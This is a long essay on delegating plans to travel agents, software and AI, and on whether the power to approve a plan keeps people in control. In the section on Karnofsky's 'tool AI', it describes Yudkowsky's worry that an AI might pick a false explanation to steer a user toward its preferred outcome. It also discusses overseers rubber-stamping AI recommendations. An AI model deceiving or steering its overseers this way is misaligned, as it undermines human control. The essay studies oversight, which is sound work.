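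In the dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson notes that a person's other ends, which may conflict, affect how best to specify any one of them, and asks how she can avoid specifying it arbitrarily. The woman also wants to save money, and she knows that her uncle tires easily. She can look for the kind of holiday that best fits her other concerns. A travel agent who specifies the holiday for her has to guess what those concerns are.

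He might come back with either of two plans, both in June and within her budget:

| | Cottage by the sea | Rail tour of Italy |
|---|---|---|
| What would make it good | Unhurried time to talk | Seeing new places together |
| What the agent has to find | A house near some of her uncle's old friends | Hotels and museum tickets in three cities |
| A free afternoon | Part of the point | A gap to fill |
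| A disappointing week | They hardly talked | They missed the best paintings |

Either plan would meet her request, and after either she could truthfully say that they had a good holiday. But the plans have different standards of success. If she mainly wanted to talk to her uncle and the agent books the tour, the agent has decided what the holiday is for, which she had left open. This is different from choosing a poor means to her end, because the tour itself may go well, with punctual trains and splendid museums.

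### Who fills in the plan?

Few people decide everything about a holiday at once, and the philosopher Michael Bratman starts his theory of planning from this fact. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he says that partial plans settle some questions about the future and so raise others about how to carry them out. Once the woman has settled on June for her holiday, she has to decide where to go. In *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman says that people leave such gaps to fill later because their resources are limited and they can't think through every detail in advance.

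Each decision also narrows the later ones, because people need their plans to be consistent. Bratman calls this a filter of admissibility. According to a review of his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also holds that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

Suppose the agent books the tour, and in May an old friend of her uncle's invites them both to lunch on the Wednesday of that week. They could easily have gone from the cottage. On the tour, they would miss the train to Florence and lose a night's hotel, so she declines. She is keeping to a plan in which the agent settled what she had left open, and she has never decided that Florence matters more than the friend.

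By letting the agent fill in the plan, she also gives up some influence over which options she will later treat as open. She can still cancel, but the bookings give her a new reason not to. If she had filled in the plan herself over several weeks, she might have kept Wednesday free.

### Finding out what an aim costs

Specification leaves the original end in place and makes it more definite. John Dewey went further in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), arguing that ends come into being during activity and change with it. In his example, people first shot and threw things, noticed results they liked, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. In Dewey's account, a wish becomes an aim only when someone works it out in terms of the available means. People had long imagined flying, but they could aim to fly only after studying how birds stay up despite being heavier than air.

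Dewey also thought that a fixed end makes people overlook the other effects of what they do. He compared this to holding a finger so close to the eye that it hides a mountain. Suppose the tour costs £1,800 and a return ticket to the uncle's village costs £60, so the woman could visit him 30 times for the price of one week in Italy. If she learns this while comparing prices, she may drop the holiday and visit him every other weekend, which would serve her wish to see more of him better than either plan.

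She can find this out without doing all the work herself. The agent could tell her what each plan costs before he books anything, and that would be enough to make her think again. But he is unlikely to mention the weekend visits, because she asked him for a holiday. Dewey's argument is therefore a good reason for people to hear about costs and alternatives before they commit, but a weaker reason for them to make every booking themselves.

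### In defence of delegation

Not every choice of detail is a choice of ends, or people could hardly delegate anything. Someone who asks a neighbour to buy a pint of milk keeps control of her aims even though he picks the carton. Many ends are also precise. "Get me to Leeds by noon on Friday for under £40" leaves the choice of train open, but most people who say it don't mind which train they catch.

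People also delegate much larger matters without losing sight of what they want. A couple who commission a house leave the architect hundreds of decisions they couldn't make themselves, and may well get a house that suits them better than one they had designed. Wiggins's reading of Aristotle gives this some support, because if specifying an end is partly an intellectual problem, someone with more experience may be better at it. A travel agent, for example, may know from other customers that three cities in a week is too many for a man who tires easily.

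Architects and doctors, though, usually consult their clients. An architect shows the client sketches before construction begins. One treatment for throat cancer may offer a better chance of survival, and another a better chance of keeping one's voice. A good doctor asks the patient which matters more, because the aim of healing doesn't settle it. These professions show that people can safely delegate a great deal when the expert notices which decisions concern the client's ends and lets the client make them.

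The woman can also reject a specification she dislikes. This protects her, but how much depends on what else she could get.

People can lose control of their ends without ever having thought about ultimate ones. Families argue about what makes a good holiday, for example, though a holiday is nobody's ultimate end. Richardson discusses a more practical objection, that ordinary people don't bother to deliberate about their ultimate ends, which on this view are an invention of philosophers. If so, someone who hands over the specification gives up only thinking that she would never have done. Richardson answers with examples of such deliberation.

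### Reverse adaptation

In the cases so far, the person's aim was vague or provisional when she handed it over. Some philosophers of technology think that tools and techniques can also alter aims that people already have. Andrew Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism* describes theories, associated with Max Weber and Jacques Ellul, according to which technology is not neutral and means can't be separated from ends. In Feenberg's summary, "how we do things determines who and what we are".

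Langdon Winner called one version of this idea "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), defining it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His examples include speed reading, which was then in fashion. People read for many reasons, and a slow reader may stop to think about what she has read, but someone who has learned to judge reading by words per minute treats such pauses as delay. In another example, American schools neglected writing because multiple-choice college entrance tests didn't measure it.

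Winner also applies the term to large organisations. After the moon landings, NASA proposed one new project after another, and in his view the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up such a team. The organisation, which had begun as a means to a goal, now needed a new one to justify keeping it.

Winner doesn't claim that every large system behaves like NASA, and in his account people still want things and make decisions. He also accepts that human needs have always depended on what was available. This makes reverse adaptation hard to identify, because Dewey's archers also adjusted their ends to their means, and Dewey thought that intelligent. The difference seems to be in what people can still take into account. The archers set up targets after noticing what they liked about shooting, while the speed reader has stopped noticing some of what she liked about books.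 Winner's examples make it plausible that reverse adaptation happens, but he chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it does.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar change in individuals in *Value Capture* (2024). A relative of his had looked forward to a long European holiday with two old friends, who both wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily total. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

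Nguyen calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She then encounters a simplified expression of a value, often a number from an institution or a device. That expression comes to dominate her reasoning in some part of her life, without any adjustment to suit her. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen gives the example of someone who joins a social media platform to connect with people.

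A person can use a number as a guide without capture. A man who wants to feel better in his body may aim for a daily step count because it is easier to follow than "feel better". If he asks himself after a few months whether the walking has helped, and changes the target when it hasn't, he is still in charge. But he may still say he cares about health while judging every day by his steps. Nguyen calls this application capture, and it is the harder kind to detect because the man would describe his goal the same way as before.

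People often agree to let tools shape their goals. They buy step counters for the motivation, much as a runner puts her shoes in front of the coffee maker to get herself to run. Nguyen admits that such devices can help people overcome weakness of will, and he is undecided about whether value capture violates their autonomy. His main objection is that mass-produced values fit individuals badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He enjoyed it only after he changed his aim to climbing elegantly. Someone who can't or won't adjust the measure misses the chance to find an aim that suits them better.

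### Counting steps, shapes and pages

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) reports six experiments on what happens when people see a count of something they do for pleasure. In the first, students had to colour in simple shapes for a full ten minutes and were not paid by the shape. Half saw a running total of the shapes they had finished.

In two experiments, students wore pedometers from morning until late afternoon. Students in the comparison groups had theirs taped shut and believed the study was about comfort. The other three experiments used a book excerpt with or without a page count. Afterwards, people rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

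| Activity | People | Amount done, without and with a count | Enjoyment, without and with a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 105 | 6.9 and 8.7 shapes | 5.13 and 4.63 |
| Walking, pedometer optional | 91 | about 1,100 and 2,900 steps | 5.33 and 4.82 |
| Walking, asked to look at the count | 100, including a third group | about 1,500 and 3,200 steps | 5.21 and 4.47 |
| Reading | 310, in three versions | 13.4 and 16.1 pages | 5.97 and 5.19 (basic version) |
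| Reading, online | 236, half with a memory task | 10.6 and 12.6 pages (no memory task) | 5.64 and 5.27 |
| Reading, free to look at the count | 66 | 14.4 and 16.7 pages | 5.37 and 4.68 |

(The step counts are typical values, converted from the logarithms that Etkin reports.)

In all six experiments, people who saw a count did more and enjoyed it less, although in two the drop in enjoyment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among walkers, enjoyment was unrelated to how far they walked, so the extra walking doesn't explain the drop. In the third experiment, one group could choose whether to look at the count. Of these people, 71 per cent looked, and the group's enjoyment fell as much as that of people who had been asked to look. Etkin's explanation is that a count makes a pleasant activity feel like work. In the larger reading experiment, the page count did not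 reduce enjoyment for students who had first read that reading is useful and educational.

The colouring experiment comes closest to what Nguyen describes. Students who saw a count on the screen produced more of what it counted, although nobody had told them that the number mattered. They also used fewer colours per shape, and independent judges found their drawings less creative.

It is harder to say whether their goals changed, because nobody asked the students what they were colouring or reading for. Etkin doubts that the count gave people a new goal of achieving as much as possible. People with a strong need for achievement reacted to the count much like everyone else, and once the count disappeared, people who had seen it did less than the others. In the online experiment, they read 3.75 pages in the last two minutes, while the others read 4.20. In the last experiment, 27 per cent of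 them chose to go on reading, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference of only about seven people.

But value capture could produce the same result. Someone who has begun to read for the page count has less reason to continue without it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could leave the count on and offer people something they would normally prefer but that doesn't add to the count, as the opera didn't add to John and Shelley's steps. The experiments also lasted between a few minutes and a day, while Nguyen has in mind people who forget over years why they bought the device. The experiments support the claim that a measure can quickly change what people do and how it feels, but they don't show that it replaces a value.

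A count can also suit a person's goal. In another study of 300 people, Etkin gave some of them the aim of reading as many pages as possible. In that group, those who saw a page count tended to enjoy reading more than those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. But people are poor at predicting how a count will affect their enjoyment. When Etkin offered 104 people a step count, 88 per cent wanted it, and on average they expected it to make walking more enjoyable. In a set of studies with 8,101 participants, *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important. If so, they tend to track the parts of life where a number that doesn't suit their goal would matter most.

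### When means and ends come apart

One way to tell whether a person can hand over only the means is to imagine every plan that would satisfy her request as worded. If she wouldn't mind which one she got, someone else can choose without deciding any of her ends. This is true when she asks for the product of two numbers, which has only one right answer, or for a carton of milk, since the cartons are all much the same. But if she asks for a holiday, the options differ in ways she would care about, so whoever picks one is settling part of her goal.

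She has to consider the whole of each plan, including its cost and what it would prevent her from doing. She also has to know enough to judge, because before she has seen the price of the tour, she may sincerely say that any good holiday will do. Finally, she has to judge the plans by what she wants from them, because someone who has come to care only about steps may be content with a holiday that leaves out the opera.

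The woman can better separate the choice of means from the choice of ends by deciding for herself what the holiday will consist of. She could decide on the cottage, the old friends and the free afternoons, and leave the agent to find a house and compare fares. The agent would still need to know whether her uncle loves trains. For most travellers the train is only a way of getting to the coast, but for someone who has loved trains since he was a boy, the journey is part of the holiday, and a cheap flight would spoil it.

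## Is the power to approve a plan enough?

The woman has to leave some of the planning to the travel agent, however carefully she describes the holiday she wants. But she can read his plan and turn it down before he books anything. If this is enough to keep her in charge, it makes little difference how much of the thinking an agent or an AI system does before she sees the result.

### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

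In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, relied on this kind of approval in an argument about AI safety. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that worried about AI systems acting on their own goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which he can "consider, use and export or discard" as he wishes. If he doesn't like it, he can change some settings and look at another.

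Karnofsky called such software a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would score best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely results and other high-scoring actions. He argued that programmers can separate these two steps in practically all modern software, so they could probably build even a very intelligent system as a tool. He expected this to be far safer, because nothing in the program would favour misleading the user.

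Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that people often can't judge a plan that is much better than their own. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not even be able to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. Designers could require the system to explain its plans, but they would then need a way to measure how good an explanation is. If the system picked the explanation that led the user to the outcome it rated best, it might pick a false one.

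Yudkowsky concluded that instructing an AI to make only suggestions was "just more English", because nobody had yet turned the instruction into a safe design. He said he had made little progress on stating precisely what people gain by approving its suggestions. He added, in a comment on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that he didn't completely deny a difference in safety.

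The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only advise people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act. This gives people a reason to drop the approval step. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described doing this on a small scale. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator let it act with as little human input as possible. Companies now sell AI agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this partly to demand from users.

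Karnofsky and his critics were mainly discussing whether very capable AI would be dangerous. But Yudkowsky's unanswered question about what people gain by approving a suggestion also applies to plans for an ordinary holiday. Economists had already studied this question in cases where people made the proposals.

### Take it or leave it

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. Romer and Rosenthal modelled such votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, the officials want to spend more than most residents do. Residents can't propose their own budget, so they have to compare the officials' proposal with what happens if they reject it.

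The same reasoning applies to one person. Suppose the woman wants six organised outings during the week with her uncle and asks an online service to plan them. The company that runs the service earns a commission on each outing and would prefer 11. She can only accept or reject the whole plan. If she rejects it, she gets no outings, because she doesn't know how to arrange them herself. She judges a plan by how far it is from six, so 12 outings would be as bad as none.

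She will accept any plan with 0 to 12 outings, because none is worse for her than no outings. The service proposes 11, and she accepts. If she knew the area and could arrange five outings herself, she would accept only a plan with five, six or seven, so the service would propose seven.

| Outings she could arrange herself | Plans she would accept | Plan she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 | 11 |
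| 2 | 2 to 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 7 |
| 6 | only 6 | 6 |

(Like Romer and Rosenthal, the table assumes that people accept a proposal that is exactly as good as their fallback.)

The woman has the same goal and the same right to refuse in every row, yet the plan she gets ranges from 6 outings to 11. Her right to refuse ensures little more than that she never does worse than her fallback. When she could arrange five outings herself, she gets seven, which is no better for her than five. When she could arrange none, she gets 11, which is five too many but still slightly better for her than none.

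Romer and Rosenthal concluded that residents can be better off if officials may collect some tax without their approval. If residents must approve all taxes, rejecting a budget may leave schools with no money at all, and residents will accept a great deal of spending to avoid that. In their words, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". A modest guaranteed budget makes it safer to vote no.

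A later change to Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected the budget often had to make do with very low spending or none, because state law based the fallback on the district's 1916 finances. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

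### Skill as a fallback

When someone rejects a plan proposed by software, what they can do instead depends partly on their own skill, so losing that skill gives the software more freedom in what it proposes. Suppose the woman could once arrange five outings herself but, after years of using the service, can manage only two. In the model, the service's proposal rises from 7 outings to 10, even though she can still refuse it.

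Applying this to tools is an inference. Romer and Rosenthal didn't write about tools, and in the Oregon study the fallback changed because of a law, not because of anyone's skill. The inference also depends on whether people who use a tool lose the skill. Studies of school calculators mostly suggest that they don't, and studies of GPS are mixed.

If the inference is right, skill matters for more than checking. A student who accepts 648 from a rigged calculator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. But the woman may know that 11 outings are too many for a man who tires easily and accept them because the alternative is a week with nothing to do, in which case a clearer explanation of the plan wouldn't help her.

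She may also have fallbacks that don't depend on her skill, such as a friend who knows the area or a second service. If two services compete for her approval, she can take the plan closer to six outings, which gives both companies a reason to offer fewer. Romer and Rosenthal's result depends on the proposer having a monopoly and on the proposal coming as a package. If the woman could delete single outings, she would cut the plan from 11 to six whatever her fallback. A collaborator in Feng and colleagues' scheme can edit a draft this way, but someone who can only accept or reject it can't.

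A group may lose control of the outcome even if it votes on every proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, analysed a legislature in which one member can keep making proposals, each tailored to what has already passed. Under a condition that they expect to hold in many settings, this member gets her favourite policy wherever the process starts. She can win a different majority at each step. A family that votes on every detail of its holiday might be led this way, but one person with steady preferences is harder to lead. The woman would reject an eighth outing if she already had a plan for seven.

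### When approval works well

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes, for example, that the proposer knows exactly what the other side will accept. A booking service that doesn't know the woman would tolerate 11 outings risks losing her by proposing that many. A travel agent who meets her once has to guess her limit. A service with a record of every plan she has accepted or rejected could estimate it much better, but still wouldn't know it for certain.

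She may also not know how good the plan is. Credible endorsements can help voters who know more about the status quo than about the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants (Lupia, 1992). A traveller who earns no commission could help her in the same way, for instance by writing in a review that the fourth castle is much like the third.

The model's most important assumption is that the proposer has interests of its own. If the service preferred six outings, it would propose six whatever her fallback was, and she would lose nothing by being unable to arrange one. The model gives no reason to worry about a proposer that shares the user's aims, such as, perhaps, a friend who plans the week because he likes her uncle.

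The model can apply to software that has no desires. The software's proposals can shift away from what the user wants because of a commission or a measure its designers chose. The shift may be slight, as when Google Maps favors fuel-saving routes, since many drivers also want to save fuel.

### Formal and real authority

The woman in this example knows what she is approving, but people often approve a plan without looking into it because checking would take too long. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how people can lose control this way. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Company executives, for instance, have formal authority over their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

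In their model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent, anyone who works on her behalf, looks for options. At first neither knows which option is best, and some are so bad that neither would choose blindly. The principal can study the options herself, and the more effort she puts in, the more likely she is to find the one she prefers. If she finds it, she picks it. If only the agent finds the one he prefers, he recommends it, and she approves because on average it is better for her than nothing. If neither does, no option is chosen. When she approves the agent's recommendation, he has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

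With simple numbers, we can calculate how much effort she should make. Her favourite option is worth 1 to her. *E* is the chance that she becomes informed, and reaching it costs her *E*²/2, so each further increase costs more than the last. The agent is informed with chance *e*. His favourite option is worth *a* to her on average, where a higher *a* means that their interests agree better. Her expected benefit, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is

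*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a* − *E*²/2

The first term covers the cases she decides, and the second covers those in which she approves the agent's choice. Raising *E* slightly gains her 1 for each additional case that she decides, but she gives up the *ae* that she would have got on average by leaving it to him. The net gain is 1 − *ae*. The extra cost is *E*, because that is the slope of *E*²/2. She should increase her effort until the two are equal, which gives

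*E* = 1 − *ae*

If *a* is 0.6, the results are:

| | Agent informed half the time (*e* = 0.5) | Agent always informed (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Her effort, and the share of cases she decides (*E*) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Share of cases the agent decides, (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Share of cases in which nothing happens | 0.15 | 0 |
| Her benefit after the cost of effort | 0.545 | 0.68 |

A better-informed agent therefore decides four times as many cases, though her right to overrule him hasn't changed. She has good reason to defer to him, since she is better off with him and does less work. But she gets her own first choice less reliably when he decides. In a special case that Aghion and Tirole describe, *a* is the chance that both prefer the same option, and otherwise the agent's favourite is worth nothing to her. Out of 100 decisions, she would then approve about 6 options that are worthless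 to her with the half-informed agent and 24 with the informed one.

If their interests agree completely, so that *a* is 1, and the agent is always informed, she should make no effort. She approves everything unread and gets what she would have chosen, so this agent does no harm either. But she has to know *a*. If she believes it is 1 when it is 0.6, she stops checking and gets a benefit of 0.60 instead of 0.68. She also can't discover her mistake from plans she doesn't study.

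Lack of time has a similar effect. If checking becomes twice as hard, her best effort with the informed agent falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and he decides 80 per cent of the cases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons why superiors lose real authority. Romer and Rosenthal had a related worry that committees of the United States Congress might become lax if they had to review too many programmes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the question of how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. People who approve one request after another from an AI agent may face this problem every day.

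The timing of approval also matters. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who can start without permission and a principal who can stop him later at some loss to herself. She then overrules him only when his choice is bad enough to justify that loss. If the travel agent books first and cancelling costs £200, the woman will put up with any plan whose faults bother her less than losing £200.

One part of Aghion and Tirole's model fits software poorly. In the model, the agent makes less effort when the principal is likely to overrule him, so the principal may gain by interfering less. This gives managers a reason to leave capable employees alone. But present-day booking software presumably searches just as thoroughly when its user often rejects its plans, so the woman has less reason to hold back from rejecting them.

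### Better advice, less attention

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to AI and changed the roles. The AI works for a company, and the human is an employee whose interests differ somewhat from the company's. In one of their examples, a lorry driver might prefer a route through a friend's town so they can have lunch together. The company decides whether the driver or the AI has the final say.

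The employee makes less effort as the AI improves, even when she has the final say, though she still makes more than she would if the AI had it. The example here uses the same simple assumptions about effort as before, and the AI's favourite option is worth 60% as much to her as her own favourite. As the AI's chance of finding the company's best option rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her effort falls from 0.70 to 0.46 if she has the final say, and from 0.5 to 0.1 if the AI has it.

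Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may profit from using a worse AI than it could have. It might choose an unreliable system so that employees keep doing their own searching, or an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations employees dislike enough to search for something better. These results concern the company's profit, and the model treats the employee's own aims as part of the problem, so it shows what happens to her attention rather than whether she keeps control of her goals.

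Some evidence suggests that attention does fall. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. He gave some recruiters, chosen at random, AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed candidates less accurately, according to the trial's summary at Innovation Growth Lab. Big Think reports that they also spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed alert and improved with practice.

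The woman in the earlier calculation put in less effort and was better off. The recruiters' lower accuracy suggests that the better advice didn't make up for their reduced effort, though accuracy doesn't measure the time they saved. Pilots in earlier experiments also sometimes accepted a poor route from planning software. Dell'Acqua tested how well recruiters judged candidates, not whether they forgot what kind of person they wanted to hire.

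### Whose priorities are in the proposal?

An AI adviser's recommendations may reflect the priorities of the company that trained it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. He tested how easily circumstances change a model's advice, using 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or stop production to find the source.

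Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms. He then repeated the dilemmas with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. When a model had at first favoured the more cautious or ethical option in a dilemma, he counted how often the pressure made it favour the commercial one.

| Model | Cases in which the advice changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training to follow instructions and values | 20 of 30 (67%) |
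| The same model after this training | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Park concludes that a company's choice of AI supplier partly determines which trade-offs it can still negotiate. The comparison between the two Llama versions somewhat exaggerates this, because before training the model chose between the options almost at random, so a little pressure could change its choice. The tested models are also small by the standards of late 2026. And many people would want an adviser that still recommends stopping contaminated production when money is short.

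A manager doesn't have to follow advice that stays the same, either. Both options were in the question, so she could choose the other one if she disagreed. She has less protection when the system draws up the list of options, or when its priorities are hard to see. In a second experiment, Park had the Llama models rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Training reduced the share of rankings that put shareholders first from 69 to 28 per cent and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 per cent. A manager who approves a plan based on such a ranking may never learn that another version of the same model would have put shareholders first.

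*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams, sets stricter conditions for approval. The person has to be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise approval can become a formality that leaves her responsible for results she couldn't control. Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests that a genuine power to override also depends on having an acceptable alternative. Even if a woman has read every objection to the plan with 11 outings and has a button to reject it, she can reject it without losing much only if she has some other way to get a good week with her uncle.

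## What happens when software drafts the plan?

Airline pilots can more easily turn down a plan than the woman who can't arrange her own outings. If a storm blocks a flight's route and software proposes a way round it, the pilot can draw another route himself and use years of experience to judge both. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of work for decades, often in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They have usually measured how well people do the job and whether they notice the software's mistakes, so most of their results are about how people check a plan rather than what they want from it.

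### Four stages of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that people can hand to a machine into four stages. For a flight heading towards a storm, they might look like this:

- Gathering information: the software displays the weather along the route.
- Analysing it: the software works out that the storm will block the route before the plane has passed.
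- Choosing an action: the software recommends flying round the storm to the north.
- Carrying it out: the software enters the new course into the autopilot.

Designers can automate each stage to varying extents. In choosing an action, for example, software might list several routes, recommend one, or adopt one unless the pilot objects. Software that recommends actions is a planning tool. Researchers say the degree of automation is higher when the machine does more within a stage or also takes over a later stage.

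In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the hardest part of the job, which is noticing that the machine has gone wrong and taking over. Because the machine handles the ordinary cases, people also get less practice for the difficult ones. *A Mature Role for Automation*, a practitioner's post on the blog Kitchen Soap, adds that designers seldom consider whether people can do the remaining tasks well, and that people have to keep up with the machine's pace.

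### Better on good days, worse on bad ones

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should help while the machine works and do harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them published with another researcher.

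Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as an aid that only diagnosed a fault and one that also recommended a repair. The researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and again by how people did with them, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the order was the same, and −1 means that it was reversed. These are the averages:

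| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| How heavy people felt their workload was | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people tended to do better at routine work and worse after a breakdown. The averages measure how consistent this pattern was across experiments, but not how much better or worse people did. An experiment with only two versions counts as 1 or −1 whenever the difference between them is statistically significant, however small.

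The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared a version that only analysed information with a more automated one that also helped to choose actions. In these, the average correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. If so, the risk to people's control of their goals would be greatest at the point where a tool starts to plan. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have supplied any data on work after a breakdown, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both.

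*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one of those two studies, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, a student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the minute-long repair. One group worked without help. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had one that also listed what to do, and a fourth had one that carried out the whole list once the student confirmed it.

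The aids improved students' performance and reduced their workload. After a breakdown, only students with the most automated aid struggled to return to manual work. So in this experiment, problems appeared when the software carried out the plan rather than when it recommended one. The −0.90 figure is therefore weak evidence that the main danger comes when software goes from analysing information to choosing actions.

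### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can be harder to notice than a breakdown, because the help doesn't stop and the advice can look exactly like right advice. Manzey and colleagues review earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which an aid that had been reliable gave a wrong diagnosis. In one experiment 21 per cent of participants followed it, and in another 75 per cent. Most of those who did had not checked all of the readings that would have exposed the mistake.

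Professional pilots can make the same error. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on aircraft icing, in which pilots had to respond differently to ice on the wings and ice on the tail. One aid showed pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both improved pilots' performance when they were right, but when the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the plane's movements that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

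This supports the idea that recommendations are riskier than information, but other results don't. The students in the simulated space capsule were about equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis whichever aid they had. In another experiment with a similar simulation, the most automated aid acted by itself unless the user stopped it. Its users spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only made recommendations, perhaps because they knew it was about to act. The versions also differed in time pressure, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

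People can also follow wrong advice after looking at the right information. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people who followed wrong advice hadn't checked all the readings, some had seen a reading that contradicted the aid and dismissed it, and others had apparently looked at that reading without taking it in. A record of what someone opened on a screen can therefore overstate how much they checked.

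### Do experts in control rooms react the same way?

Most of these experiments used students, who had learned a simple task a few hours earlier. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included anyone but students, and one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that automation reduced it. Only one measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

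Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews follow realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

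Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- What failed was a valve in the plant, while the software that supported the crews went on working.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.
- There may have been too few crews to detect a real effect on performance.
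- Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment couldn't compare good days with bad ones.

The objection about the valve seems the most serious, because it means the experiment may show that a sound planning aid helps people in an emergency but can't show what they do when the aid's plan is bad. The objection about readings is less damaging here, because people can't judge a plan without knowing what is important. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusions in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), while Wickens and colleagues consider the question open. Both sides want more research with experts in realistic settings.

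### Thirty pilots and four storms

An older experiment did give experts a bad plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested software for changing a flight's route after take-off. The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They trained on the software for about an hour and a half, then worked through four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

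All of them had a map of the United States showing the current weather and a forecast for one hour later. They could keep up to four routes on the screen and compare arrival times and remaining fuel. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- *Sketching.* The pilot clicked on the points he wanted to fly through. The computer then calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
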